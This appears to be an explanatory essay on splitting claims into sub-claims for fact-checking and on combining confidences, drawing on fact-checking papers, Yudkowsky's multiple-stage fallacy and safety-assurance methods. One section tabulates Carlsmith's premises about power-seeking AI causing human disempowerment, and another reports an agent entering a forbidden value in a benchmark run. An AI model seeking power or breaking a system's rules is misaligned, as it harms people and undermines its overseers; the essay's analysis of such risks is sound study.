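Researchers in automated fact-checking have measured some effects of decomposition. In a typical system, a language model splits a text into short claims, a search finds evidence for each, and a second model, the verifier, decides whether the evidence supports it. The usual reason for splitting is that an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative, as Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) note in describing *CLAIR-Fin*, a system that answers questions about financial documents.

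Splitters have an easier task than the council in one respect, because the assertions they need to find are already in the sentence. The sentence "The roundabout reduced injury crashes" doesn't mention the speed limit, so a splitter that keeps to the text would not produce a sub-claim about it.

The practice of scoring a text by its atomic facts comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The score of a text is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports:

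score = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

FActScore tested three systems by asking each for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators corrected a machine-made split of each biography into single facts, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in a biography from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The results are dated because the systems are from 2023, but the method is still used.

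Min and colleagues state three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all the facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but arguments do not fit the second. If four of five linked sub-claims hold, the score is 80%, even if the conclusion depends on the false one. The score also does not count omissions, so a system can raise it by writing less.

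### How the split changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, changed only the splitting method. They applied several methods to the same biographies, which Min and colleagues had collected for 500 people from each of 12 language models. Depending on the method, the average number of sub-claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score from 24.1% to 35.3%.

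Most of the spread in the scores comes from one method, which used a grammatical parser and produced sub-claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without it, the averages range only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The differences can be larger for a single model. GPT-4's biographies, for example, scored between 51.1% and 56.1% under the remaining methods. A gap of two or three points between two systems may therefore mean little if different people split the texts.

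Wanner and colleagues judge a split by coverage, coherence and atomicity, and illustrate them with an erroneous sentence: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A split that yields only "Babbage was a mathematician" has low coverage, so the errors go unchecked. One that adds "Babbage was a dancer" has low coherence because that claim is not in the sentence. "Babbage was a French mathematician" has low atomicity because "mathematician" is right but "French" is wrong. Coherence and coverage together make up the equivalence rule, since coherent sub-claims each follow from the sentence and sub-claims with full coverage jointly imply it.

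Atomicity is a separate and more doubtful requirement. Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that yields the most sub-claims supported by the original sentence. Their own method did best, with 42.3 supported sub-claims per biography. They based it on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, which holds that all facts consist of simple properties and relations of individuals. When they split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock by hand in this way, one sub-claim was that he died on the 29th day of a month. The sentence supports that sub-claim, but a reviewer would probably have no reason to check it separately.

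### Splitting too finely, and repairing the damage

The smaller a claim is, the more it depends on the text around it. Decontextualisation, rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand and check it alone, works in the other direction. Suppose the council writes, "The roundabout opened in May 2021, and police recorded 12 injury crashes there over the next three years, half the previous figure." Split as finely as possible, this becomes:

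- The roundabout opened.
- Something opened in May 2021.
- Police recorded crashes.
- The crashes numbered 12.
- The figure halved.

Each line conveys one piece of information, and none is much use. Records from any town would confirm that police recorded crashes, and nobody could check that "the figure" halved without asking which figure. A repaired version puts the context back, with the location and the earlier figure taken from elsewhere in the council's report:

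- The Mill Lane roundabout opened in May 2021.
- Police recorded 12 injury crashes at the Mill Lane roundabout in the three years after it opened in May 2021.
- Police recorded 24 injury crashes at the Mill Lane crossroads in the three years before the roundabout opened in May 2021.

A reader could check any of these sub-claims without further context, but they are no longer atomic, because each one includes the date the roundabout opened. If it actually opened in July, all three are wrong, and a score that counts facts would record that one mistake three times.

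Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, resolve the conflict by dropping atomicity as a criterion, observing that it has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into a claim about each state, but one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They instead ask whether the claims follow from the source, cover everything verifiable in it, and stand alone.

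Metropolitansky and Larson also replace the usual test of whether a claim stands alone, which is a person's impression that it is clear. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version, and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the missing context matters. One of their examples is "John Smith supports government regulations", extracted from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim seems clear, but a checker might find Smith opposing regulation of something else and call it false. Missing context can also matter when the verdicts agree. "Miller has been described as an architect" comes out true if the search finds a Miller who designs buildings, though the source called Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

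Their extraction system, Claimify, discards unverifiable content, sets aside sentences whose ambiguity the context can't resolve, and then splits the rest into claims. It puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reader can see what the system added. They compared it with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's chatbot. About 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source, against 89% to 99% for the others. It correctly included or left out 87.9% of the pieces of information, against 76.9% for the next best system. The systems differed much less on the context test. With evidence from Google, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, against about 78% of the others'.

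Another option is to keep the short claim and put the context beside it. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, showed annotators each sub-claim both with and without added context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a checker that verifies each atomic fact, then verifies it again with the full claim as context. Keeping the context beside the claim is probably better for a human reviewer, since the map can show the parent claim next to the leaf.

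### When splitting makes the verdict worse

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that whether small claims are easier to verify than large ones depends on the verifier. They split claims from Wikipedia using three methods and gave the pieces to two verifiers. The last two columns of the table below give balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, in per cent.

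| Splitting method | Sub-claims per claim | AlignScore (weaker) | MiniCheck (stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2 | 74.7 |
| WiCE | 3.1 | 56.3 | 76.8 |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9 | 71.1 |

The weaker verifier gained up to two points, while the stronger one lost three to nine. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the stronger verifier, had already reported that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised verifiers, at two to four times the cost. It advised against splitting claims until doing so clearly improved accuracy.

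Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a verifier's accuracy on a claim of complexity k. Without splitting, overall accuracy is A(k₀)(1 − e), where e is the chance that the search returns misleading evidence. With splitting, it is A(k₁)(1 − E₁)(1 − E₂), where k₁ is the lower complexity of the pieces, E₁ is the error from splitting, and E₂ is the combined error from several searches. Suppose, using invented values, that e is 5% and E₁ and E₂ are each 10%. If a weak verifier's accuracy rises from 70% on whole claims to 85% on pieces, its overall accuracy rises from 66.5% to 68.9%. If a strong verifier's accuracy rises only from 85% to 90%, its overall accuracy falls from 80.8% to 72.9%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, so the formula is more a way to organise their results than a test of the explanation.

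They inspected cases where splitting a claim had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Some splits had lost context or a logical relation such as "because", and others contained vague references, redundant fragments or altered meanings. The way they combined the scores must also have mattered. They took the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores for the pieces and accepted the claim if the mean exceeded 0.5. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.3, so one mistaken low score is enough to reject a true claim.

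A lenient rule has the opposite fault, because it can accept a claim that is partly false. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with three parts, in which strong evidence for two can hide the fact that the third is false. Checking each part separately exposes the false one. But the paper gives two different rules for combining the results. In one place it uses the majority label, which would make this claim true because two of its three parts are true. Elsewhere it says that one refuted part refutes the whole claim, which gives the correct result here.

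Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how the evidence supplied with each sub-claim affects verification. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. A language model then judged the whole rumours. Without splitting, its macro F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.564. This rose to 0.627 when the model received the sub-claims, the human labels and the matching evidence. When every sub-claim came with the same undivided evidence instead, the score was 0.587, and the gain over no splitting could be due to chance. On a larger dataset, with neither human labels nor matching evidence, splitting lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

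People had already labelled every leaf in the test that produced the 0.627 figure, yet the model still often misjudged the parent. Some of the labels were "unverified", which left the model to guess, but the result is consistent with the council case, where correct answers about the leaves do not settle the top claim. Akhter and colleagues also recommend verifiers that abstain when unsure, but their evidence for this is thin. With matching evidence, the labels from a model that abstained often led to 0.584, and those from one that abstained less led to a slightly higher 0.596.

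Results conflict on whether splitting helps with claims about numbers. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a 31.6% improvement in macro F1 from splitting, while *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting lowered performance, mainly because some sub-questions were not central to the claim and misled the model. The later system already generated several lines of reasoning for each claim, which covered many of the aspects that splitting would have separated.

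Small faults in a split don't always matter much. A manual check of 120 splits in *VetScore* (2026), a paper on answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11. Correcting those 11 splits changed their scores by an average of 0.07.

### When to stop

Bloomfield and colleagues split a claim until evidence can directly support or refute each final claim. *ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar rule. Its system first searches for evidence on the whole claim, then divides the claim, such as by time, place, person or cause, only if the evidence is too weak for a verdict. The system outperformed its competitors by 4 to 24 percentage points, but it also searches differently, so the stopping rule may not explain the improvement.

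Stopping too early can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a system didn't split a statement with several parts, its verifier tended to approve the statement on evidence for only some of them. Results from Hu and colleagues suggest a rough upper limit on the number of pieces. They joined single-sentence claims into texts of one to nine sentences and had a model split each text into a set number of pieces. Accuracy was always highest when there were no more pieces than sentences.

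Even a very small claim may need several pieces of evidence. Walden and colleagues traced claims in Wikipedia biographies to the articles' cited sources and found that the support was often spread over two or three sentences, on average about nine sentences apart. Splitting such a claim further would not help, because the sentences support it only when taken together.

These considerations suggest leaving S1 on the council's list as it is. Its two numbers come from the same police records, so one reviewer can check them together. S4 should be split further because it depends on both whether the comparison junctions were similar and whether the calculation was right. Checking the first might require a traffic engineer, and checking the second a statistician.

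## Combined confidence: from sub-claims to the top claim

Suppose a reviewer has looked at the evidence for the council's four sub-claims and is 95% confident of S1 (recorded crashes fell from 24 to 12), 90% of S2 (recording practice did not change), 90% of S3 (traffic did not fall) and 70% of S4 (the fall in crashes is larger than chance and regression to the mean would produce). Confidence here means the reviewer's own probability that a claim is true. The council will want one figure for the top claim, and how to get it depends on how the sub-claims relate to one another and to the top claim.

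### The product rule and its bounds

The probability that all four sub-claims are true is

P(S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3 ∧ S4) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × P(S4 | S1, S2, S3)

where the vertical bar means "given". If the sub-claims are independent, learning that some are true would not change the reviewer's confidence in the others. The conditions then drop out, which leaves the product rule:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.54

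So although the reviewer thinks each sub-claim is probably true, the chance that all of them are true is only slightly better than even.

If the reviewer doesn't know how the sub-claims depend on one another, the four figures give only a range. All four cannot be true unless S4 is, so the upper bound is 0.70. For the lower bound, the reviewer adds up the doubts: 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.55. The probability that at least one sub-claim is false can't exceed this sum, which counts any case where two are false twice. All four are therefore true with a probability of at least 0.45. For n sub-claims with confidences p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the Fréchet bounds:

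max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The combined confidence is 0.70 if the other three sub-claims fail only when S4 does, and 0.45 if no two ever fail together. This range widens quickly with more sub-claims. For ten sub-claims at 0.9 each, it runs from 0 to 0.9.

### A cause that several sub-claims share

Sub-claims often fail together because they rely on the same source. Suppose the council's traffic counters supplied the vehicle counts for S3, and the statistician also used the counters to choose junctions with similar traffic for S4. A fault in the counters would weaken both S3 and S4.

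A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement, arrows show which statements depend directly on which, and each node has a table of probabilities. Here the shared cause gets its own node:

```
           The counters work
              /         \
             v           v
   S3: traffic        S4: the fall is larger
   did not fall       than chance would produce
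```

The reviewer fills in the tables, here with invented values:

| | Counters work (probability 0.9) | Counters faulty (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| S3 is true | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| S4 is true | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Averaged over the two columns, confidence is still 0.9 in S3 and 0.7 in S4. But the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.25 ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.63 if they were independent. With S1 and S2 included, the probability that all four are true rises from 0.54 to 0.57.

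The network makes more difference when new evidence arrives. If an engineer finds that the counters were faulty, S3 drops to 0.18 and S4 to 0.25, and the probability that all four hold falls to 0.04. A reviewer who corrected only S3 would get 0.11. To use the network, someone has to notice the shared cause and supply the extra probabilities.

### From the sub-claims to the top claim

The calculations so far give the probability that S1 to S4 are all true. That would also be the probability of the top claim if the two were equivalent, but the council's decomposition does not meet the equivalence rule. Suppose the reviewer gives the top claim 0.9 if all four sub-claims are true, since something else might have made the junction safer. If at least one is false, the reviewer gives it 0.3, since the roundabout might have worked anyway. Then:

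P(top claim) = 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.46 ≈ 0.62

If the dependence between the sub-claims is unknown, the same calculation gives a range of 0.57 to 0.72. The value of 0.3 is crude, because the chance that the roundabout worked would differ depending on whether the argument failed because police recording changed or because traffic fell. Leaving the term out would be worse, because it would assume that the roundabout failed whenever the council's argument did.

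The calculation also helps a reviewer decide what to check next. Under independence, raising S4 from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring the top claim to 0.72, while raising S1 to 1 would bring it only to 0.64. The step from the sub-claims to the top claim can matter more than either. If the reviewer learns about the lower speed limit and cuts the 0.9 for that step to 0.5, the top claim falls to 0.41, even if the four sub-claims don't change.

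### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argued in 2016 that people should not estimate probabilities by multiplying at all. He described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages that must occur before an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages to winning the Republican presidential nomination, gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance of passing each, and put his overall chance at 2%. By the time of Yudkowsky's post, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

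One surprising result cannot show that 2% was too low a forecast. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later statement of the argument, grants this but faults Silver's figures for implying that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only an even chance at each of the others. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and the later probabilities have to account for that. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that S1, S2 and S3 are all true has also learned that the council's staff are careful, and should probably raise the probability of S4 above 0.7.

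Forecasters know the formula, but Yudkowsky thinks they give too little weight to the condition. People who imagine that Trump has won four stages revise their picture of the world much less than people who watch it happen. A comment under his post gives an example from cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had broken the chance of success into many steps, and his figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the reason would probably be something unexpected, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely to succeed too.

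Yudkowsky also argues that people leave out other routes to the outcome. The product gives the probability that every listed stage occurs, but the outcome may not need all of them. In the roundabout example, the 0.3 accounts for those other routes.

Yudkowsky also says that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing more stages. Ten stages at 0.98 each give a combined probability of 0.82, but someone who writes 0.9 for each to avoid sounding overconfident gets 0.35.

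Yudkowsky singled out Kaufman's estimate as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes on purpose, because one route was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair, since the formula is a theorem and a reviewer can add a term for other routes. A more serious problem is that it is hard to imagine a condition vividly enough, because no extra term will fix that.

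The case for multiplying is that people also tend to overrate a conjunction when they judge it as a whole. They may even find a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If four independent sub-claims each have a confidence of 0.9, the chance that all four are true is 66%, but a reviewer who gives one overall figure may not notice how many things have to be true at once and may feel about 90% certain. Finding a bias in one method therefore doesn't show that the other is better. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time", though this is one person's recollection and not a test of the method.

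### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which first appeared in 2021, is a well-known published use of the method. It is included here to show how the calculation works, as its numbers are too old to serve as a current forecast. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Its six premises lead to the conclusion that an existential catastrophe will occur by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each premise is assigned a probability conditional on the earlier premises being true.

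Carlsmith's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those of two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% |
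| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% |

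Carlsmith discusses most of the objections that Yudkowsky raised. Because a catastrophe could happen even if some premise were false, he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. In an appendix, he repeats the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he was trying to keep his figures consistent. In favor of splitting a claim into premises, he notes that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He repeated the point in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he did not accept that worries about multiple stages were a reason to stop breaking claims down.

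The product is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. Raising both of Carlsmith's 40% premises to 57% would be enough to double it. His product ranged from about 1% with low premise values to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The twelve reviewers who let Open Philanthropy publish their figures gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A separate group of 21 forecasters with strong records had a median estimate of 1%. The product does little to settle the question when estimates vary this much, but comparing the probabilities people give each premise shows where they disagree. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that people could build such systems by 2070. Nearly all of the difference between their products comes from the third and fifth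 premises, so those would be the most useful ones for them to discuss.

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the 44% product of his own six figures. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and the gap suggests that he saw substantial risk outside the listed route. Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate, objected to the decomposition itself. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he calls 5% much too low. He thought survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right, so survival was the outcome to break into stages. Multiplying the stages will make whichever outcome is broken down look unlikely, so it would be sensible to break down both and check whether their probabilities add up to 100%.

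### Calculating confidence in safety arguments

The same problem arises in engineering when someone must decide whether the argument for a system's safety is strong enough to put the system into service. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments. Five use Bayesian networks, one uses a weighted average, and six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which separate disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence about it.

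Most of the proposals came with an example in which the calculation gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, tried to reproduce each example and succeeded with ten of the twelve. They then looked for a similar argument on which the same technique gave an implausible result, and found one for nine of the techniques. Only two of the twelve proposals included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to field a critical system.

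One of the nine was a proposal by Denney, Pai and Habli, whose example calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average. The inputs are confidence in the software's specification and confidence in a proof about the software. An average of this kind breaks down on the council's argument. With equal weights, the four sub-claims average 0.86. Now suppose the reviewer discovers that the police did stop recording minor crashes, so that confidence in S2 is zero:

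(0.95 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.64

The argument from crash records now fails, yet the average of 0.64 is higher than the 0.54 that the product rule gave when all four sub-claims held. An average, like FActScore's share of supported facts, can stay high when a linked sub-claim is false, whereas the product would be zero.

A counterexample shows only that a technique sometimes fails. As Graydon and Holloway say, the technique might still do better on average than the alternatives, but establishing that would take experiments or historical studies.

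The product rule has the opposite weakness with convergent support. Suppose the council adds a fifth sub-claim, its finding that drivers now cross the junction more slowly, with a confidence of 0.9. The product falls from 0.54 to 0.48, although the council has more evidence than before. For related reasons, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend their earlier rules, the product and the sum of doubts (the lower Fréchet bound), for general use. Both rules always gave very low confidence at the top of a large argument and took almost no account of its structure. For example, 50 independent sub-claims at 0.99 each have a product of 0.61.

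In Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, the formula for combining confidence depends on why the author split the claim. If two sub-claims address the same worry in different ways, as testing and code analysis might, confidence in the claim they support can be higher than confidence in either one. If they cover different circumstances, another formula applies. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the counterexamples from 2016 do not affect this method. They use it only after separately checking that the argument is logically sound, so the resulting number is never the sole basis for a decision.

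They also give a historical example for each side of the dispute over numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, a misunderstanding that a number would have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty.

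Another response is to calculate with words instead of numbers. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, think engineers rarely use the numerical methods partly because the results are hard to interpret. Nobody can say why 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not, and a manager may misread 0.93 as a 7% chance that the system will fail. The methods also take a lot of work. One needs four values for every leaf and at least three for every step.

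In Certus, a small programming language, an engineer instead describes confidence in a piece of evidence with terms such as "high" or "very low". Each term stands for a fuzzy set, which a value can belong to fully or partly. In one illustration, values from 0.6 to 0.8 belong fully to "high", while values between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9 belong partly. The engineer then writes a rule for each step. For the council, a rule might set confidence in the top claim to "low" if any of the four sub-claims is "low" or worse, and otherwise to the level of the weakest sub-claim. The rules can also include objections, which lower the resulting confidence.

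The rules are easy to read, and a reviewer can dispute one without knowing probability theory, but they can still be wrong. The one ready-made rule in Certus converts the terms to scores from 0 to 6 and averages them, so one sub-claim at "certain" and another at "zero" give "med". For linked sub-claims, this is the same mistake as the 0.64 above. Diemert and Weber have applied Certus to part of a safety argument for a car's cruise control, but have not yet studied whether it is usable or gives trustworthy results.

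### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, have since tested the product rule on cases where the truth of the top claim is known. In each case, the top claim is that an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools) completed its task. The method estimates the probability of that claim from the record of a single run.

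A language model first builds a tree of sub-claims, either by splitting a claim according to the equivalence rule or by restating a general claim in terms of the particular task. If the task was to fix a bug in a function that calculates averages, the top claim might split into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The model might then restate the first as "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once". Next, the model attaches evidence from the record to each leaf claim and labels each piece as supporting the claim, undermining it, or showing that something remains unverified. In a separate call for each leaf, a model gives a probability that the leaf is true. The product of these probabilities is the confidence in the top claim.

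The test used three benchmarks, each with an automatic check of whether the agent had succeeded. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software, the agents succeeded in 73% of 900 runs. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers office workflows such as handling personnel cases, they succeeded in 39% of 975 runs. On SkillsBench, which consists of long and varied tasks, they succeeded in 49% of 219 runs.

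King and colleagues mainly measured calibration, or how well stated confidence matches the success rate. They sorted the runs by confidence into ten groups and averaged the gap between mean confidence and actual success in each group, so lower is better. These are the results with the language model Qwen-3.8 27B:

| Method | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
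| Ask the model for its confidence | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Ask it to reason by breaking the claim down, then give its confidence | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Use the probability the model assigns to the wording of the agent's last action | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The model was far too confident when it judged a claim as a whole. Even when the prompt told it to break the claim down, its confidence was above 90% in most runs on every benchmark. This fits the case for multiplying the confidences of the sub-claims, at least for language models.

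A further test on 495 other runs separated the effect of drawing the graph from the effect of using it. When the model only reasoned along the lines of a graph, the calibration error was 0.38. When it received a finished graph and judged the top claim directly, the error was 0.35. When it scored each leaf separately and the scores were multiplied, the error fell to 0.10, so nearly all of the improvement came from this last step. A reviewer who reads a well-made map and then forms an overall impression may be losing most of its benefit, though nobody has shown that people behave like the model.

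The rule for combining the scores also mattered. King and colleagues applied several rules to the same graphs, using a separate set of office tasks and a set of artificial software repairs.

| Rule | Office tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the leaves | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Upper Fréchet bound (the weakest leaf) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Lower Fréchet bound (sum of doubts) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 |

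A more complex rule, which needs labelled examples to learn from, did better than the product on the software repairs (0.07) but worse on the office tasks (0.25).

These results do not show that the sub-claims were independent or that the decompositions were sound. King and colleagues had three language models judge 300 of the graphs. On SWE-Bench Verified, the judges rated Qwen's sub-claims sufficient for their parent claim in 67% to 82% of checks, depending on the judge. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, they rated Qwen's sub-claims necessary in only 42% to 64% of checks, and its restatements equivalent to the original in 14% to 48%. Graphs built by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to equivalence, and their sub-claims were rated sufficient in 92% to 99% of checks on SWE-Bench Verified. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's final estimates were less well calibrated than Qwen's on all three benchmarks.

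GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were too low, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Its average product was 0.15 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where the agents succeeded in 39% of runs, 0.59 on SWE-Bench Verified (against 73%), and 0.40 on SkillsBench (against 49%). Qwen's averages were within a few points of the success rate on all three benchmarks. Its decompositions were worse, so its good calibration may be partly luck, with the multiplication roughly offsetting leaf scores that were too high.

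Two other results support the same conclusion. The first measures ranking, the chance that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. On SWE-Bench Verified, the graphs scored 0.57 and simply asking Qwen scored 0.66, while on the other two benchmarks the methods were about equal. So the graphs mostly corrected the general level of confidence and were not clearly better at telling good runs from bad. For the second result, every method was adjusted with a single correction for overconfidence, fitted on separate runs. The error from simply asking fell from 0.49 to 0.16 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and from 0.41 to 0.14 on SkillsBench. After the same correction, the graphs still had lower error, at 0.07 and 0.06, but the gap was much smaller.

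A low calibration error can also make a useless method look good. The word-probability method in the first table had an error of only 0.10 on SWE-Bench Verified because it gave nearly every run a figure close to the overall success rate. Its ranking score of 0.47 was no better than guessing.

The graphs give a reviewer both a confidence estimate and a way to trace where it came from. In one run on EnterpriseOps-Gym, the agent had completed its task, but the top claim's confidence was only 0.08. Most of the doubt came from a single leaf, the claim that the agent had followed the system's rules, which had a confidence of 0.10. The evidence under it cited a step where the agent entered a forbidden value. The agent had later corrected the value, but the graph contained no record of the correction. A reviewer who looked up that step and read on would find the correction and could overrule the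 estimate.

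## Independent checking: what makes a sub-claim reviewable on its own

Tracing a doubt to a single leaf claim helps only if someone can then judge that claim without reworking the rest of the argument. People call this kind of check "independent", but they also use the word for a check by someone with no stake in the result. A statistician employed by the council may be able to examine S4 (the fall is larger than chance and regression to the mean would produce) without settling any other claim, but still want a particular answer. Even a professor abroad with no stake in the town may be unable to judge S2 (recording practice did not change) because the police will not release their reporting rules.

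Both senses differ from the statistical independence that the product rule requires. For example, separate reviewers can examine S3 and S4 even though both rely on the same traffic counters.

### Four conditions, tried on S2 and S4

A reviewer can check a sub-claim on its own if its wording makes sense alone, its evidence is attached and accessible, the author has written down what would count against it, and any assumptions it shares with other sub-claims are listed. As the council wrote them, S2 and S4 fail most of these conditions, although they look like good candidates because one is a question about police work and the other is a question for a statistician.

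"Recording practice did not change" leaves out whose practice, which crashes and which years. Decontextualisation adds these details: "Between May 2018 and May 2024, police used the same practice in deciding which injury crashes at the Mill Lane junction to record." S4 has a deeper problem. "The fall" refers to the figures in S1, so a statistician who doubts those figures cannot accept S4 as it stands. Rewriting S4 as a conditional solves this: "If recorded injury crashes fell from 24 to 12, the fall is larger than chance and regression to the mean would produce." The statistician can accept this version while someone else checks the police records.

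The evidence under S2 is the police reporting rules, which show only what officers were supposed to do. Officers could have stopped attending minor crashes without any change in the rules, so the reviewer also needs attendance logs. For S4, the reviewer needs the list of comparison junctions, the reason for choosing them, their crash counts and the calculation. From the published result alone, the reviewer could confirm only that the council copied it correctly.

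An author who has not written down what would count against a claim can explain away whatever the reviewer finds. Hospital records would be a good test of S2. If the local hospital treated as many people from crashes at Mill Lane after the opening as before, while police records halved, recording practice probably changed. For S4, the council should set a threshold before doing the calculation.

The shared assumptions are the easiest to overlook. A roundabout takes up more ground than a crossroads, so a collision thirty metres up an approach road might have counted as a crash "at the junction" in one period and not in the other. S1, S2 and S4 all assume that the boundary stayed the same. If each reviewer takes this for granted, nobody checks it. With all four repairs, and some more invented figures, S4 becomes:

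- S4: If recorded injury crashes at the Mill Lane junction fell from 24 to 12 between the three years before May 2021 and the three years after, the fall is larger than chance and regression to the mean would produce.
  - Evidence: crash counts for 40 junctions that had an equally bad three years and that nobody rebuilt, the rule for choosing them, and the calculation
  - Would count against it: crashes halved at more than two of the 40
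  - Shared assumptions: the traffic counters work (also S3), and "the junction" covers the same stretch of road throughout (also S1 and S2)

Making each sub-claim reviewable on its own is worth the effort because specialists can then divide the review among themselves. The statistician doesn't need to know how the police log a crash. Two reviewers who disagree about the roundabout may find they disagree only about whether the 40 junctions are comparable, much as Carlsmith and Thorstad differed mainly over two premises.

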